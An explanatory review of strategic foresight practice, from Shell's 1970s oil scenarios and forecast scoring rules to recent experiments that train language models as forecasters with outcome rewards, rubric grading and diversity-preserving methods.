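# Training AI systems for long-range strategic foresight and testing whether they are good at it

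## What strategic foresight is and how forecasts are scored

Strategic foresight is the practice of scanning for change, describing alternative futures and testing assumptions to inform a decision that someone has to make now. Governments and companies use it for choices that will bind them for decades, such as where to build a port or whether to order a fleet of tankers, when nobody can predict those decades with much confidence. The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) describes horizon scanning and foresight as systematic ways to stimulate thinking about the medium and long-term future, and so produce evidence for planning and setting priorities.

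Researchers now train and test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as forecasters. Most of this work concerns a narrower task than strategic foresight, the point forecast, which is a single probability or number given in answer to one defined question, such as whether a central bank will cut its rate before June. The horizon (the time until someone can check the answer) is usually weeks or months. Researchers score the forecast at the question's resolution, when the answer becomes known. It is far from obvious that a system that does this well would also be good at strategic foresight.

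The term "strategic foresight" has two meanings. In management research, it means judging accurately how things will turn out. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) defines it as the capacity to form accurate judgments about uncertain, high-stakes outcomes before they unfold, and tests it by asking which of two crowdfunding projects would raise more money. In futures studies, it means exploring alternatives. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) contrasts prediction, which estimates how a system will probably evolve, with foresight, which considers the full range of possible futures, including unexpected ones, and which of them people would want. A system could be very good at ranking crowdfunding projects without ever proposing a future it wasn't asked about.

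The wider practice of strategic foresight consists of three tasks. The first is scanning for weak signals, which are early and ambiguous signs of a change that may later matter. Scanning is how people find questions worth asking, whereas a point forecast starts with a question that has already been written. The second is scenario building, which produces several plausible but not necessarily likely accounts of how the present could develop, whereas a point forecast gives one number. The third is surfacing hidden assumptions, the unstated beliefs that must hold for a plan or a forecast to work. Point forecasts rest on such beliefs too, but the number does not show them, and a forecaster can do well for years while relying on an assumption that is about to fail.

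### Shell in the early 1970s

The standard example is Royal Dutch/Shell, whose planners worked through a disruption of the oil supply on paper about a year before the real one in October 1973. The fullest account is Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*. Pierre Wack ran the planning, so he is an interested party, though he is fairly candid about what went wrong.

From 1965 Shell planned six years ahead with a system called Unified Planning Machinery, on the assumption that existing trends would continue. The oil market had been oversupplied for years, but two longer-range studies, one of the year 2000 and one with a fifteen-year horizon, then indicated that it was likely to become a sellers' market with almost no spare capacity, in which the Gulf states would supply whatever the rest of the world could not.

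One of the group's first scenarios, in 1971, continued existing trends, while the others varied the tax that producer governments took, the rate of economic growth, and the competition from coal and nuclear power. The scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but top management could not use them. Wack concluded that they only quantified uncertainties everyone already knew about and gave managers no basis for exercising judgment.

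The planners studied the actors one by one. Iran's reserves would soon be shrinking relative to its output, which gave it a reason to prefer higher prices to larger volumes. By oil-company logic, Saudi Arabia would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but that would earn more than its government could usefully spend. Wack's team sorted the exporters by their reserves and by their ability to absorb the income, and concluded that no country had plenty of both, so none had both the means and the motive to produce what the forecasts required. There were signs of this in 1972 that were not forecasts themselves but were the kind of thing scanning is supposed to catch. In February a trade paper reported the Saudi oil minister's remark that crude left in the ground would be far more profitable than money in the bank. Natural gas production in the United States levelled off the same year, which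 pushed the growth in American energy demand onto imported oil.

In September 1972 the planners showed top management six scenarios in two families. In the A family a supply disruption arrived in 1975, when the agreement fixing the producers' take came up for renegotiation, and the scenarios differed in the response: private enterprise, government intervention, or no solution and an energy crisis. The B family assumed that enough oil would somehow be available, much as most Shell managers believed, and then spelled out what that belief required. One of its members, B3, needed three miracles:

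- Explorers would have to find huge reserves everywhere at once. Shell's own staff put the chance at 30% for each oil province taken singly. (If the provinces were independent, three of them would all come good less than 3% of the time.)
- Producer countries would have to run down their only valuable resource at the convenience of their customers, and leave the proceeds in the bank for inflation to eat.
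- With no spare capacity left, nothing could go wrong: no wars in the region, no accidents, no unexpected peak in demand.

This is an example of surfacing a hidden assumption. Shell's refinery budgets depended on producers depleting their reserves to suit buyers like Shell, but presumably nobody there had ever stated that assumption in a budget.

A single forecast of the 1975 oil price, even a correct one, would have given managers a number without explaining who would cause the rise, why, or what else would change with it. The scenarios explained these things, and by 1973 the planners had turned them into separate messages for different parts of the company. They told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions. They told refiners and shippers that their industry was about to become a low-growth one, after decades in which oil demand had grown faster than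 the economy. They told each national company that it would have to find its own response, because the shock would affect each country differently. In 1972 the planners had expected the disruption in 1975, and it came in the autumn of 1973, but the preparation did not depend on the date. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise holds that Shell's method was never really about prediction.

Shell's 1972 presentations were also only a partial success. Wack estimated that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on them in the months that followed, and the embargo persuaded many of the others.

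### How practitioners judge scenarios

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios with software, collects five criteria for judging scenarios from the literature. A scenario is plausible if it can happen, even if it is unlikely, and practitioners treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. It is internally consistent if its parts fit together. A scenario in which a cartel enforces an embargo after the cartel has fallen apart, for example, would be inconsistent. A scenario is relevant if it offers a specific insight that bears on the decision at hand, so relevance depends on the reader. It is challenging if it contradicts what the organisation conventionally expects. The fifth criterion is that the scenarios in a set must differ from one another in structure, rather than being variations on one base case.

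Shell's 1971 scenarios seem to have been plausible and consistent but neither challenging nor of much use for any decision. B3, one of the most instructive scenarios in the set, was implausible by design, and Wack called its supply requirements an impossibility. The criteria are a fair guide to what practitioners want, but not every useful scenario meets them all.

### The Brier score and calibration

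Point forecasts are much easier to judge. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. The forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.25.

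The squaring matters. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*. The score to expect is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p*

= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on the forecast *q*, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting certainty, so the rule would not be proper. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper, and its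 penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Calibration, a related but separate measure, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Checking this takes many resolved questions, because a single outcome is compatible with almost any probability. Good forecasts also need to separate likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose fifty of a hundred questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who says 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated but useless, and scores 0.25. Another forecaster says 0.8 on fifty questions, forty of which turn out "yes", and 0.2 on the other fifty, ten of which do. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.16, for separating the likely from the unlikely. Superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy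 in forecasting tournaments and now a common yardstick for AI systems, have to be well calibrated and make this separation.

These rules are now also used to train AI systems. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it produces answers by repeating that prediction. Such training favours text that resembles what people have written. Reinforcement learning adds a step in which each of the model's answers receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more probable. Csaszar and colleagues note that this feedback commonly comes from people, but it can also come from events. If the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, a forecast of 0.7 on something that then happens receives −0.09. Over many questions, the model gets the highest reward by stating the probability that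 the evidence supports, whereas an improper rule would train it to exaggerate.

### Why a set of scenarios has no such score

A Brier score can't be calculated without a probability, and Shell's planners attached none to the scenarios they presented. Adding probabilities would not make the scores informative, because a scenario is a chain of many events, and the chance that all of them occur as written is close to zero. A planner could assign 0.001 to every detailed scenario and get a nearly perfect score without telling the managers anything.

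The outcome is also weak evidence of how good the scenarios were. The 1973 crisis resembled the A family rather than the B family, but a set ranging from "serious disruption" to "no disruption" was bound to include something like what happened. If the crisis had never come, the A scenarios would still have described something that could have happened, which was all they were meant to do. Scoring the set by its resemblance to events would also count B3 as a miss, even though its purpose was to show managers how much their optimism assumed.

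Judging scenarios by the results of the decisions people make with them does not work well either. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) give three reasons in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*: too many outside factors affect the result of a long-range decision for anyone to credit the method, firms rarely publish how they make strategy, and practitioners each do scenario planning in their own way. They argue that one can instead test whether scenarios change the judgment of the people who use them.

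### Does scenario planning improve human decisions?

Large organisations have used scenario planning for half a century, but the evidence that it works is thin. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of 52 pieces of research, found little compelling evidence for the large benefits that advocates often claim, and remarked that much of the case rests on a few classic corporate stories. It identified only one empirical study that measured organisational performance, which found that firms using scenarios in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, had higher profits and returns on capital. Phadnis and colleagues point out that the causation could run the other way, since stronger firms may be the ones that can afford scenario planning. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*,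 still found a notable lack of academic evidence on how the process produces its supposed effects.

Much of the experimental work concerns bias, particularly overconfidence, on which the early studies contradict each other. In Phadnis and colleagues' summary, MBA students in a 1993 experiment widened the ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests less confidence, while psychology undergraduates in a 1996 experiment became more confident in their fifty-year forecasts than a control group. Newby-Clark, Ross and Buehler call past psychological research on considering alternative outcomes equivocal. They cite one experiment in which people who gave reasons both for and against their hypothesis were less overconfident, and another in which starting with an optimistic or a pessimistic prediction of when they would finish a task made no difference to people's forecasts or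 accuracy.

Phadnis and colleagues studied working experts at three planning workshops for American transport agencies. Participants judged real investments in roads, railways and ports over a thirty-year horizon. At two of the workshops, the researchers measured confidence before participants saw any scenario and again after they had compared several. More than half of the individual judgments changed, but overall confidence stayed about the same, so the workshops gave no evidence that scenarios reduce overconfidence. At the port workshop, average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814.

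The researchers had randomly assigned each expert to one scenario within each type of organisation, and experts' judgments tended to shift in line with their scenario. At the port, when experts changed their minds about an investment, 63% of the changes were favourable if the investment looked useful in their scenario, and 69% were unfavourable if it looked wasteful. A single vivid scenario can therefore sway an expert's judgment whether or not that influence is warranted. When experts compared several scenarios at the third workshop, the share of recommendations for committing to specific projects, the least flexible option, fell from 65% to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible options nearly doubled, to 23%.

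That shift towards flexibility is probably the best evidence that scenarios affect experts roughly as their advocates say. The lack of a control group is a serious limitation, though: the agencies wanted usable advice from everyone in the room, and a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. Nor could anyone tell whether the new judgments were better, because the outcomes were thirty years away.

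Laboratory studies can use controls, but their tasks are artificial. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found that, among 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved self-reported decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, participants played a strategy game in which they had to abandon an approach that had stopped working. Analysing multiple scenarios helped them switch, mainly by fostering belief in a new strategy, though how much it helped depended on how well they had been doing before.

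Scenario planning has a weak record on surprise, where one would most hope for an advantage over forecasting. The European Environment Agency cites an examination of 20 scenario studies of American national security, all of which tended to extrapolate current concerns. In another comparison, of 22 scenario studies, only half included any discontinuity, and none of those built on formal models did. Part of the reason may be the standard technique, in which planners pick the two most important and uncertain driving forces and cross them to make four scenarios. Developments that do not fit the grid look illogical, so the planners discard them as inconsistent. Because internal consistency is one of the five quality criteria, a team can lose surprising futures by applying the criteria carefully. The review suggests building scenarios up from sample trends instead, and treating any claim that a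 future is "inconsistent" as possibly just one participant's assumption.

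## Training experiments that reward accurate forecasts

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models using the scores for point forecasts as an outcome reward, a training signal computed from what happened. The trained models nearly always forecast better than before, but it is much less clear that they would be any better at judging the next ten years.

### How the training works

A training run needs thousands of scored forecasts, and nobody wants to wait months for each one. Researchers therefore use events that have already happened but that the model cannot know about, because its knowledge stops where its training text stops. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, set out one version of the procedure:

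1. A program freezes a collection of dated news at some past date and writes yes-or-no questions about what will happen next.
2. A separate language model reads the later news and decides whether each event happened. Questions that it can't settle with high confidence drop out.
3. The model in training gets a question and some articles published before the freeze. Everything later stays hidden.
4. The model reasons through the question four separate times and ends each attempt with a probability.
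5. The software scores the four forecasts against the outcome and shifts the model towards the reasoning in the better attempts.

The last step uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's own reward. Suppose the four attempts end in forecasts of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reward is the negative of the Brier score. The average reward is −0.235 if the event happens and −0.335 if it does not.

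| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Advantage | Reward if it does not | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.49 | −0.255 | −0.09 | +0.245 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.015 | −0.25 | +0.085 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | +0.075 | −0.36 | −0.025 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | +0.195 | −0.64 | −0.305 |

If the event happens, the update mostly strengthens the reasoning that led to 0.8, even though that reasoning may be wrong. If the evidence supported 0.6, the average advantages over many similar questions would be −0.055, +0.025, +0.035 and −0.005, so the forecast of 0.6 would gain the most, but by a small margin. The training signal is therefore right on average but very noisy in any single step.

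The update changes the probability of every word in an attempt, not just the final number. If attempts that start by considering how often similar events happen tend to score better, the model will start that way more often, even though nobody labelled it as good.

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.165 if the event happens and 0.201 if it does not, so dividing gives extra weight to the cases where it happens. The forecast that the training favours moves from 0.6 to about 0.65, and the attempt that answered 0.8 now gains on average instead of losing. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove a general version of this result for questions with any number of possible outcomes. With large groups, the training pushes the model towards a probability for each outcome proportional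 to *q*/σ, where *q* is the probability that the evidence supports and σ is the spread of the model's scores if that outcome occurs. When they trained models with and without the division, the probabilities got steadily worse with it, although the models picked the right outcome about as often as before.

### Results on yes-or-no questions

Turtel and colleagues work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that makes question-generating software, so they have an interest in the result. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions dated from July 2024 to January 2025, using the logarithmic score as the reward. They then tested it on later questions, 500 of them generated by the same software and 293 written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. Calibration error here is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened,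 after sorting forecasts into ten bins.

| Model | Metaculus: Brier | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated: Brier | Generated: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, one forecast | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, one forecast | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

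The Brier score improved by 27% on the Metaculus questions and by about 19% on the generated ones, and the calibration error on Metaculus roughly halved. The trained model also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters. Taking the median of seven answers served as a control, because it removes some random error without any training. It hardly helped, so training did more than reduce random error.

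However, the model's starting score of 0.247 was barely better than it would have got by answering 0.5 to every question. Much of the improvement probably came from the model learning to make fewer confident mistakes, which is useful but isn't the same as seeing further ahead.

The same approach works on documents other than news. American public companies must list their main risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but they rarely say how likely those risks are. In *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) turned these lists into 6,109 questions about 1,953 companies and used each company's later filings to settle them. One question asked whether the betting company DraftKings would disclose by June 2025 that a state ban had ended its operations anywhere in the United States. On 500 held-out questions, the trained Qwen3-32B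 practically tied with OpenAI's GPT-5, scoring 0.1979 to GPT-5's 0.1986, while always giving the historical frequency scored 0.2238. The trained model was more clearly ahead on calibration, with an error of 0.029 against GPT-5's 0.081. Training helped most on questions about events that either happen or don't, such as lawsuits and acquisitions, and made the model very slightly worse on questions about revenue.

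In that experiment, the company had already named the risk and the software had already turned it into a question. The reward improves the model's estimate of how likely a danger is once someone else has noticed it. The model gets no reward for spotting a danger that the filing leaves out, which is what scanning is meant to do.

In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) trained a model built on the open GPT-OSS-120B to predict supply shocks from news. They defined a shock as a rise of more than one standard deviation, in the following month, in an index of supply disruption for a country or product. The trained model scored 0.0791, where lower is better. Forecasting the historical frequency of shocks scored 0.0952, and GPT-5 scored 0.1203. Among the 10% of cases that each model rated most likely to be shocks, about 35% were shocks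 for the trained model and 9% for GPT-5.

They also used an automated evaluator to check how the reasoning had changed. The share of answers that started from a base rate rose from 9% to 50%, and the share that set out an explicit forecasting model rose from 25% to 96%. The share that linked evidence to the outcome rose only from 67% to 70%. Training seems to have improved statistical discipline more than understanding of supply chains. The researchers started the training data in 2022 to avoid the extreme volatility of the pandemic. That is sensible for a stable monthly forecast, but it leaves out the largest supply shock of recent decades, the kind of event that planners most want warning of.

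### Does chance in the outcomes prevent learning?

A forecaster who gives a die a one-in-six chance of landing on six is right, but no single roll can earn that forecast a perfect score, because the die either lands on six or doesn't. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford master's-level thesis, Levy (2025) tested whether a model can learn anything from this kind of feedback.

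Levy trained three versions of a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first was rewarded based on the true answer. The second was rewarded based on a weighted coin flip that imitated a real event, which either happens or doesn't. If the answer was 60, the flip gave 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. The third was rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly. After 512 problems, the version trained on true answers got about 75% right and the one rewarded for formatting got about 67.5%. The coin-flip version averaged about 65% over several runs, slightly worse than the version that got no feedback about the answer.

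Levy then trained models on real questions from Polymarket, a betting site where the price of a contract implies a probability. Rewarding agreement with the market price worked quickly. Three small models all became better at matching prices than Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though this isn't quite the same as predicting events better. Training on actual outcomes failed, and the models, which could look things up in old versions of Wikipedia, ended up answering 50% to every question.

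These results are weaker evidence against outcome rewards than they first appear. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regretted keeping the division by the standard deviation and said it weakens the thesis's outcome-based results. Future-as-Label omitted this division and used a much larger model and thousands of questions, and its model did learn from outcomes. Chance slows learning and can hide the signal in a small experiment, but it does not prevent learning.

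*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether to reward a model for matching market prices or actual outcomes depends on how many comparable events there are. When there are few, the market price is the better guide, because a single outcome is a poor estimate of a probability. With many, luck averages out and outcomes become the better guide, since they don't carry the market's errors. A model trained only on prices would also struggle to beat the market. This is a problem for long-range strategy, where comparable events are scarce and a model that merely repeats the consensus isn't much help.

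### Questions without a list of answers

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model on open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model has to come up with a name and then say how likely that name is to be right. A yes-or-no question would give the model a possibility that it might not have thought of.

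The researchers built the training set, OpenForesight, from about 248,000 news articles published from June 2023 to April 2025. One language model wrote up to three questions per article and another checked them, which cut 745,000 candidates to 52,183. More than 40% of the questions that the checking model selected contained their own answer, so the pipeline rewrote or discarded them. Without this step, training made the model worse. The researchers used a fixed news archive instead of live web search, because websites change after publication and search rankings can reflect later events. They supplied only articles published at least a month before each question's resolution date.

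Their first reward was a version of the Brier score. If the model gives one answer with probability *q*, it earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² when the answer is right and −*q*² when it is wrong. Suppose the answer has a chance *c* of being right. The expected reward is:

*c*(2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *c*)*q*² = 2*cq* − *q*²

The expected score is highest when the model reports its true chance of being right (*q* = *c*), and it then equals *c*². A good guess at a hard question, with a 10% chance of being right, therefore earns 0.01 on average, while answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero earns 0. Guessing on such questions gained the model almost nothing, and it answered "Unknown" in about 40% of cases.

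Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding one point for a correct answer. The same 10% guess now earns 0.11 on average, and because the extra point does not depend on the stated probability, honesty still pays. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Rewarding correctness alone did not work either, since it made the stated probabilities worse than useless. The combined reward can teach a model to commit to a specific, unlikely-looking possibility and still admit that it is unlikely. But it pays for only one answer per attempt, so it does not encourage the model to lay out a range of futures. (Other experiments reward sets of answers.)

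The finished model, OpenForecaster8B, has only 8 billion parameters. It was tested on 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets not used in training. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B and named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B, though less often than some other large models.

In a side experiment, training only on yes-or-no questions hardly improved open-ended forecasts, and training only on open-ended questions did not improve yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus. The researchers therefore needed both kinds of question in the training set.

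### Training the research as well as the forecast

In all these successful experiments, someone else chose what the model read. A human forecaster has to find the evidence and revisit the question as news arrives. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment for practising both, with 1,568 resolved Polymarket events and 18.8 million dated news articles. The model receives a question as of a past date and can search the archive, read articles and run calculations, but it cannot see anything published later. After it forecasts, the environment moves to a later date and the model answers the same question again. Access to these tools improved the Brier scores of all 12 models tested, but every one still did worse than the market price at the time.

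AlphaBet, the system that Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained in this environment, starts from the open model GLM-4.5-Air. The researchers score the forecast made on each date against the final outcome, so one event provides several training examples, including early ones when little information was available. On events from March to May 2026, the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.624. These scores add up the squared errors over all the options, so they run higher than those for yes-or-no questions. Spreading the probability evenly scored 0.771.

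The paper splits a forecaster's error into an information gap, from failing to find available evidence, and a reporting gap, from turning the evidence into the wrong probability. To see which gap had shrunk, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the model found before and after training, then had different models forecast from each set. The articles found after training improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the original by about 0.06, and it was still 0.035 ahead when neither had any articles. Most of the gain therefore came from stating better probabilities. Other models also did better with the articles found after training, which suggests that the model's research did improve somewhat.

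Training on several dates per event also helped; a version trained on only one scored 0.668. The advantage was largest for early forecasts, at 0.072 for those made more than 14 days before the event closed, compared with 0.017 for those made within three days. Training on several dates also provided almost four times as many distinct training situations, which could explain some of the advantage. A notebook that carried the model's beliefs from one date to the next did not help. Each forecast was rewarded separately, so a useful note received no credit for improving a later forecast.

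### Grading the reasoning

A forecast that is right by luck earns the same outcome reward as one that is right through sound reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by advanced AI systems at 30 live Polymarket questions. Attempts that overstated the evidence or changed a probability without good reason were right about as often as attempts with no such errors. Outcome rewards over a small number of questions would therefore reward bad reasoning about as often as good reasoning.

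Their alternative, DeepForecaster, changes both how the model works and what earns a reward. As it researches, the model can stop to write down a belief state: its current probabilities and the reasons for them, the evidence so far, what it has searched for, and what it still needs to find out. The program then clears away everything else and the model carries on from that summary. A separate language model grades each stretch of work on five things:

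- whether the searches aimed at information that matters for the forecast
- whether the sources were reliable and relevant
- whether the reasoning kept facts apart from assumptions and considered competing scenarios
- whether the probabilities had a defensible basis
- whether the summary was faithful to what the model had found

Inventing facts, or some other serious fault, brings a fixed penalty. The grader never learns the outcome.

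The main version, with 35 billion parameters, scored 0.151 on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.184 (lower is better). On 126 Polymarket questions from a single week, it scored 0.147, compared with 0.153 for the closest rival, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 0.134 for the market itself. With so few questions from such a short period, the 0.006 gap between the two models is weak evidence that one forecasts better than the other.

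It is also hard to tell how much the grading contributed. On the Polymarket questions, the original model scored 0.221. The belief states alone lowered this to 0.193, and training on examples of their use lowered it to 0.162, so about four-fifths of the improvement came before any grading. But on ForecastBench, nearly all the improvement came with the grading. A second version, trained with the same grades but a different algorithm, scored only 0.176 on ForecastBench.

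This kind of reward comes closest to strategic foresight. It directly rewards separating facts from assumptions and considering competing scenarios, and researchers could apply it to a question about 2040 because it needs no outcome. The weakness is the grader. Turtel and colleagues point out that a model acting as judge looks at the same information as the forecaster and can pass on its own biases. If the forecaster and the grader share an unstated assumption, grading against a rubric will not expose it, whereas events eventually would.

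### Does skill on short questions carry over to long ones?

The training questions in these experiments resolve quickly.

| Experiment | Reward | Time from forecast to outcome in training |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, news | Logarithmic score | Days to several weeks |
| Turtel and colleagues, supply chains | Logarithmic score | The following month |
| Chandak and colleagues | Correctness plus Brier score | About a month after the latest article supplied |
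| Turtel and colleagues, company filings | Brier score | About eight months in the published examples |
| Ye and colleagues, AlphaBet | Brier score on each date | From two days to several months, within a nine-month window |

None of these experiments tested a model trained on short-term questions against the outcomes of questions that take years to resolve, so the evidence that the skill carries over is indirect.

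Some of that evidence is encouraging. Calibration learned from forecasting carries over to other tasks. Chandak and colleagues found that forecasting practice also improved it on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning. Starting from base rates and avoiding extreme probabilities should help at any horizon. Training on several dates helped AlphaBet most on its earliest forecasts, although those included any made more than two weeks ahead.

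The closest thing to a direct test used questions that resolve as late as 2028. Chandak and colleagues could not score the model's answers for accuracy, so they checked whether the answers were consistent with one another. For example, the probabilities that something will and will not happen should add up to one. They report in their main text that training improved consistency by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but the detailed results in their appendix show improvements of 15% and 4%. On the check that the two probabilities add up to one, the model got worse by 46% and 37% on those measures. Even a large improvement would be weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecaster's answers can be consistent and still wrong.

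*Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) studies a different kind of forecasting, in which a model predicts series of numbers such as commodity prices. A program improves the model's written guidance by trial and error, without changing the model itself. Guidance developed for forecasts 12 steps ahead beat guidance developed for 3 steps ahead, even on 3-step forecasts. This is transfer from long horizons to short ones, the opposite of what the claim requires. If anything, it suggests training on questions with the longest horizons available.

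The reasons for doubt seem stronger. One is that a model can do well over a few weeks by assuming that most things will stay as they are, but that assumption often fails over ten years. A model rewarded on monthly questions about oil supply in the late 1960s would probably have learned to expect plenty of oil, and would have scored well until 1973. The reward would have strengthened the belief that Shell's planners had to uncover and challenge.

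Another problem is that the training covers a narrow span of history. Lee and colleagues note that events from before a model's knowledge cutoff are hard to train on, because the model can recall the answer instead of working it out. They propose workarounds, such as choosing past events that models remember poorly. But they warn that a model trained only on a limited period after the cutoff picks up the biases of that period. For example, a model trained on economic questions from a boom may do badly in a slump. The news questions in Future-as-Label covered seven months, and adding more questions from the same months would not expose the model to a different kind of period.

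Forecasting training has also transferred poorly across much smaller changes than the move from next month to the next decade. Practice on yes-or-no questions barely helped with open-ended ones, though the two sets also came from different sources, a prediction market and news articles. When Ye and colleagues applied Chandak and colleagues' training method to GLM-4.5-Air and let the model do its own research, it searched less than the untrained model and had a worse Brier score on Forecast-Dojo (0.765 against 0.731), though it improved on a second benchmark.

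Lee and colleagues suggest training on longer-range questions without waiting for them to resolve, by scoring today's forecast against a later market price or a later forecast from a better-informed model. A five-year question could then give feedback after one year. So far they have supported this with a simulation rather than a trained model, and the feedback would be only as good as the later price or forecast.

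A fairly simple experiment could test whether training on short-range questions improves long-range forecasts. Researchers could train one copy of a model on questions lasting up to a month, then compare it with a copy that lacks this training on questions lasting a year or more. Until somebody does this, the safest reading is that outcome rewards make models better calibrated and somewhat better informed over weeks and months. Planners can reasonably hope that some of this improvement extends to longer forecasts, but they can't count on it.

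## Training experiments that reward several possible answers

A planner wants to compare several possible futures, but the experiments described so far reward a model for one forecast at a time, which can make it stop mentioning alternatives. Several groups have therefore started to reward models for whole sets of answers, though mostly in medicine, trivia and creative writing rather than forecasting.

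### Why rewarding one answer narrows a model

Suppose three futures are possible, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model earns one point for naming the one that happens. If it always names the first, it earns 0.5 on average. If it names each future as often as that future occurs, it earns only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The best policy is therefore to always name the first, even though that is wrong half the time.

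If the model can name two futures, naming the first and second succeeds 80% of the time. Asking a single-answer model twice does worse. The model that always names the first future repeats itself and still succeeds 50% of the time. The model that matches the probabilities includes the right future in two independent answers 60% of the time, because the two answers are often the same.

Training on single forecasts also scores the probability the model states, but this gives the model no reason to mention its second most likely answer. The AlphaBet system of Ye and colleagues spreads its probability over several outcomes, but it is given those outcomes in the question rather than generating them itself.

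Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show how training produces this narrowing. In their simplified model, the push on each answer equals its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. For the model that matches the probabilities, the advantages are +0.12, −0.08 and −0.18, so the pushes are +0.06, −0.024 and −0.036. The model then gives the first future more often, and the next update strengthens it further.

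This feedback can also eliminate answers that are just as good. Suppose a model gives one right answer to a question 40% of the time, another right answer 30% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 30%. Both right answers have an advantage of 0.3, but the push each one gets is its advantage times its probability, which is 0.12 for the first and 0.09 for the second. The first answer's lead therefore grows only because it was already more common.

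Sinha and colleagues correct this by dividing each reward by how often the answer appeared among the model's attempts. In theory, the model then gives each answer in proportion to its average reward, so 50%, 30% and 20% of the time in the example. On a test grid with four equally good targets, ordinary training settled on one of them and the corrected version found all four. A more common remedy is to penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling without this penalty. The penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy, and it only helps if the original model was reasonably capable.

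Training a model to imitate other models' answers can reduce diversity more than reinforcement learning does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through each stage of its training and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The version built for step-by-step reasoning lost 62% of its original diversity when it learned to imitate worked answers from just two other models, and reinforcement learning later restored a little. Versions that skipped imitation and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity on average. Reinforcement learning removed more diversity where one method of solving a problem dominates. On school arithmetic, the general-purpose version lost 37% of its original diversity at this stage.

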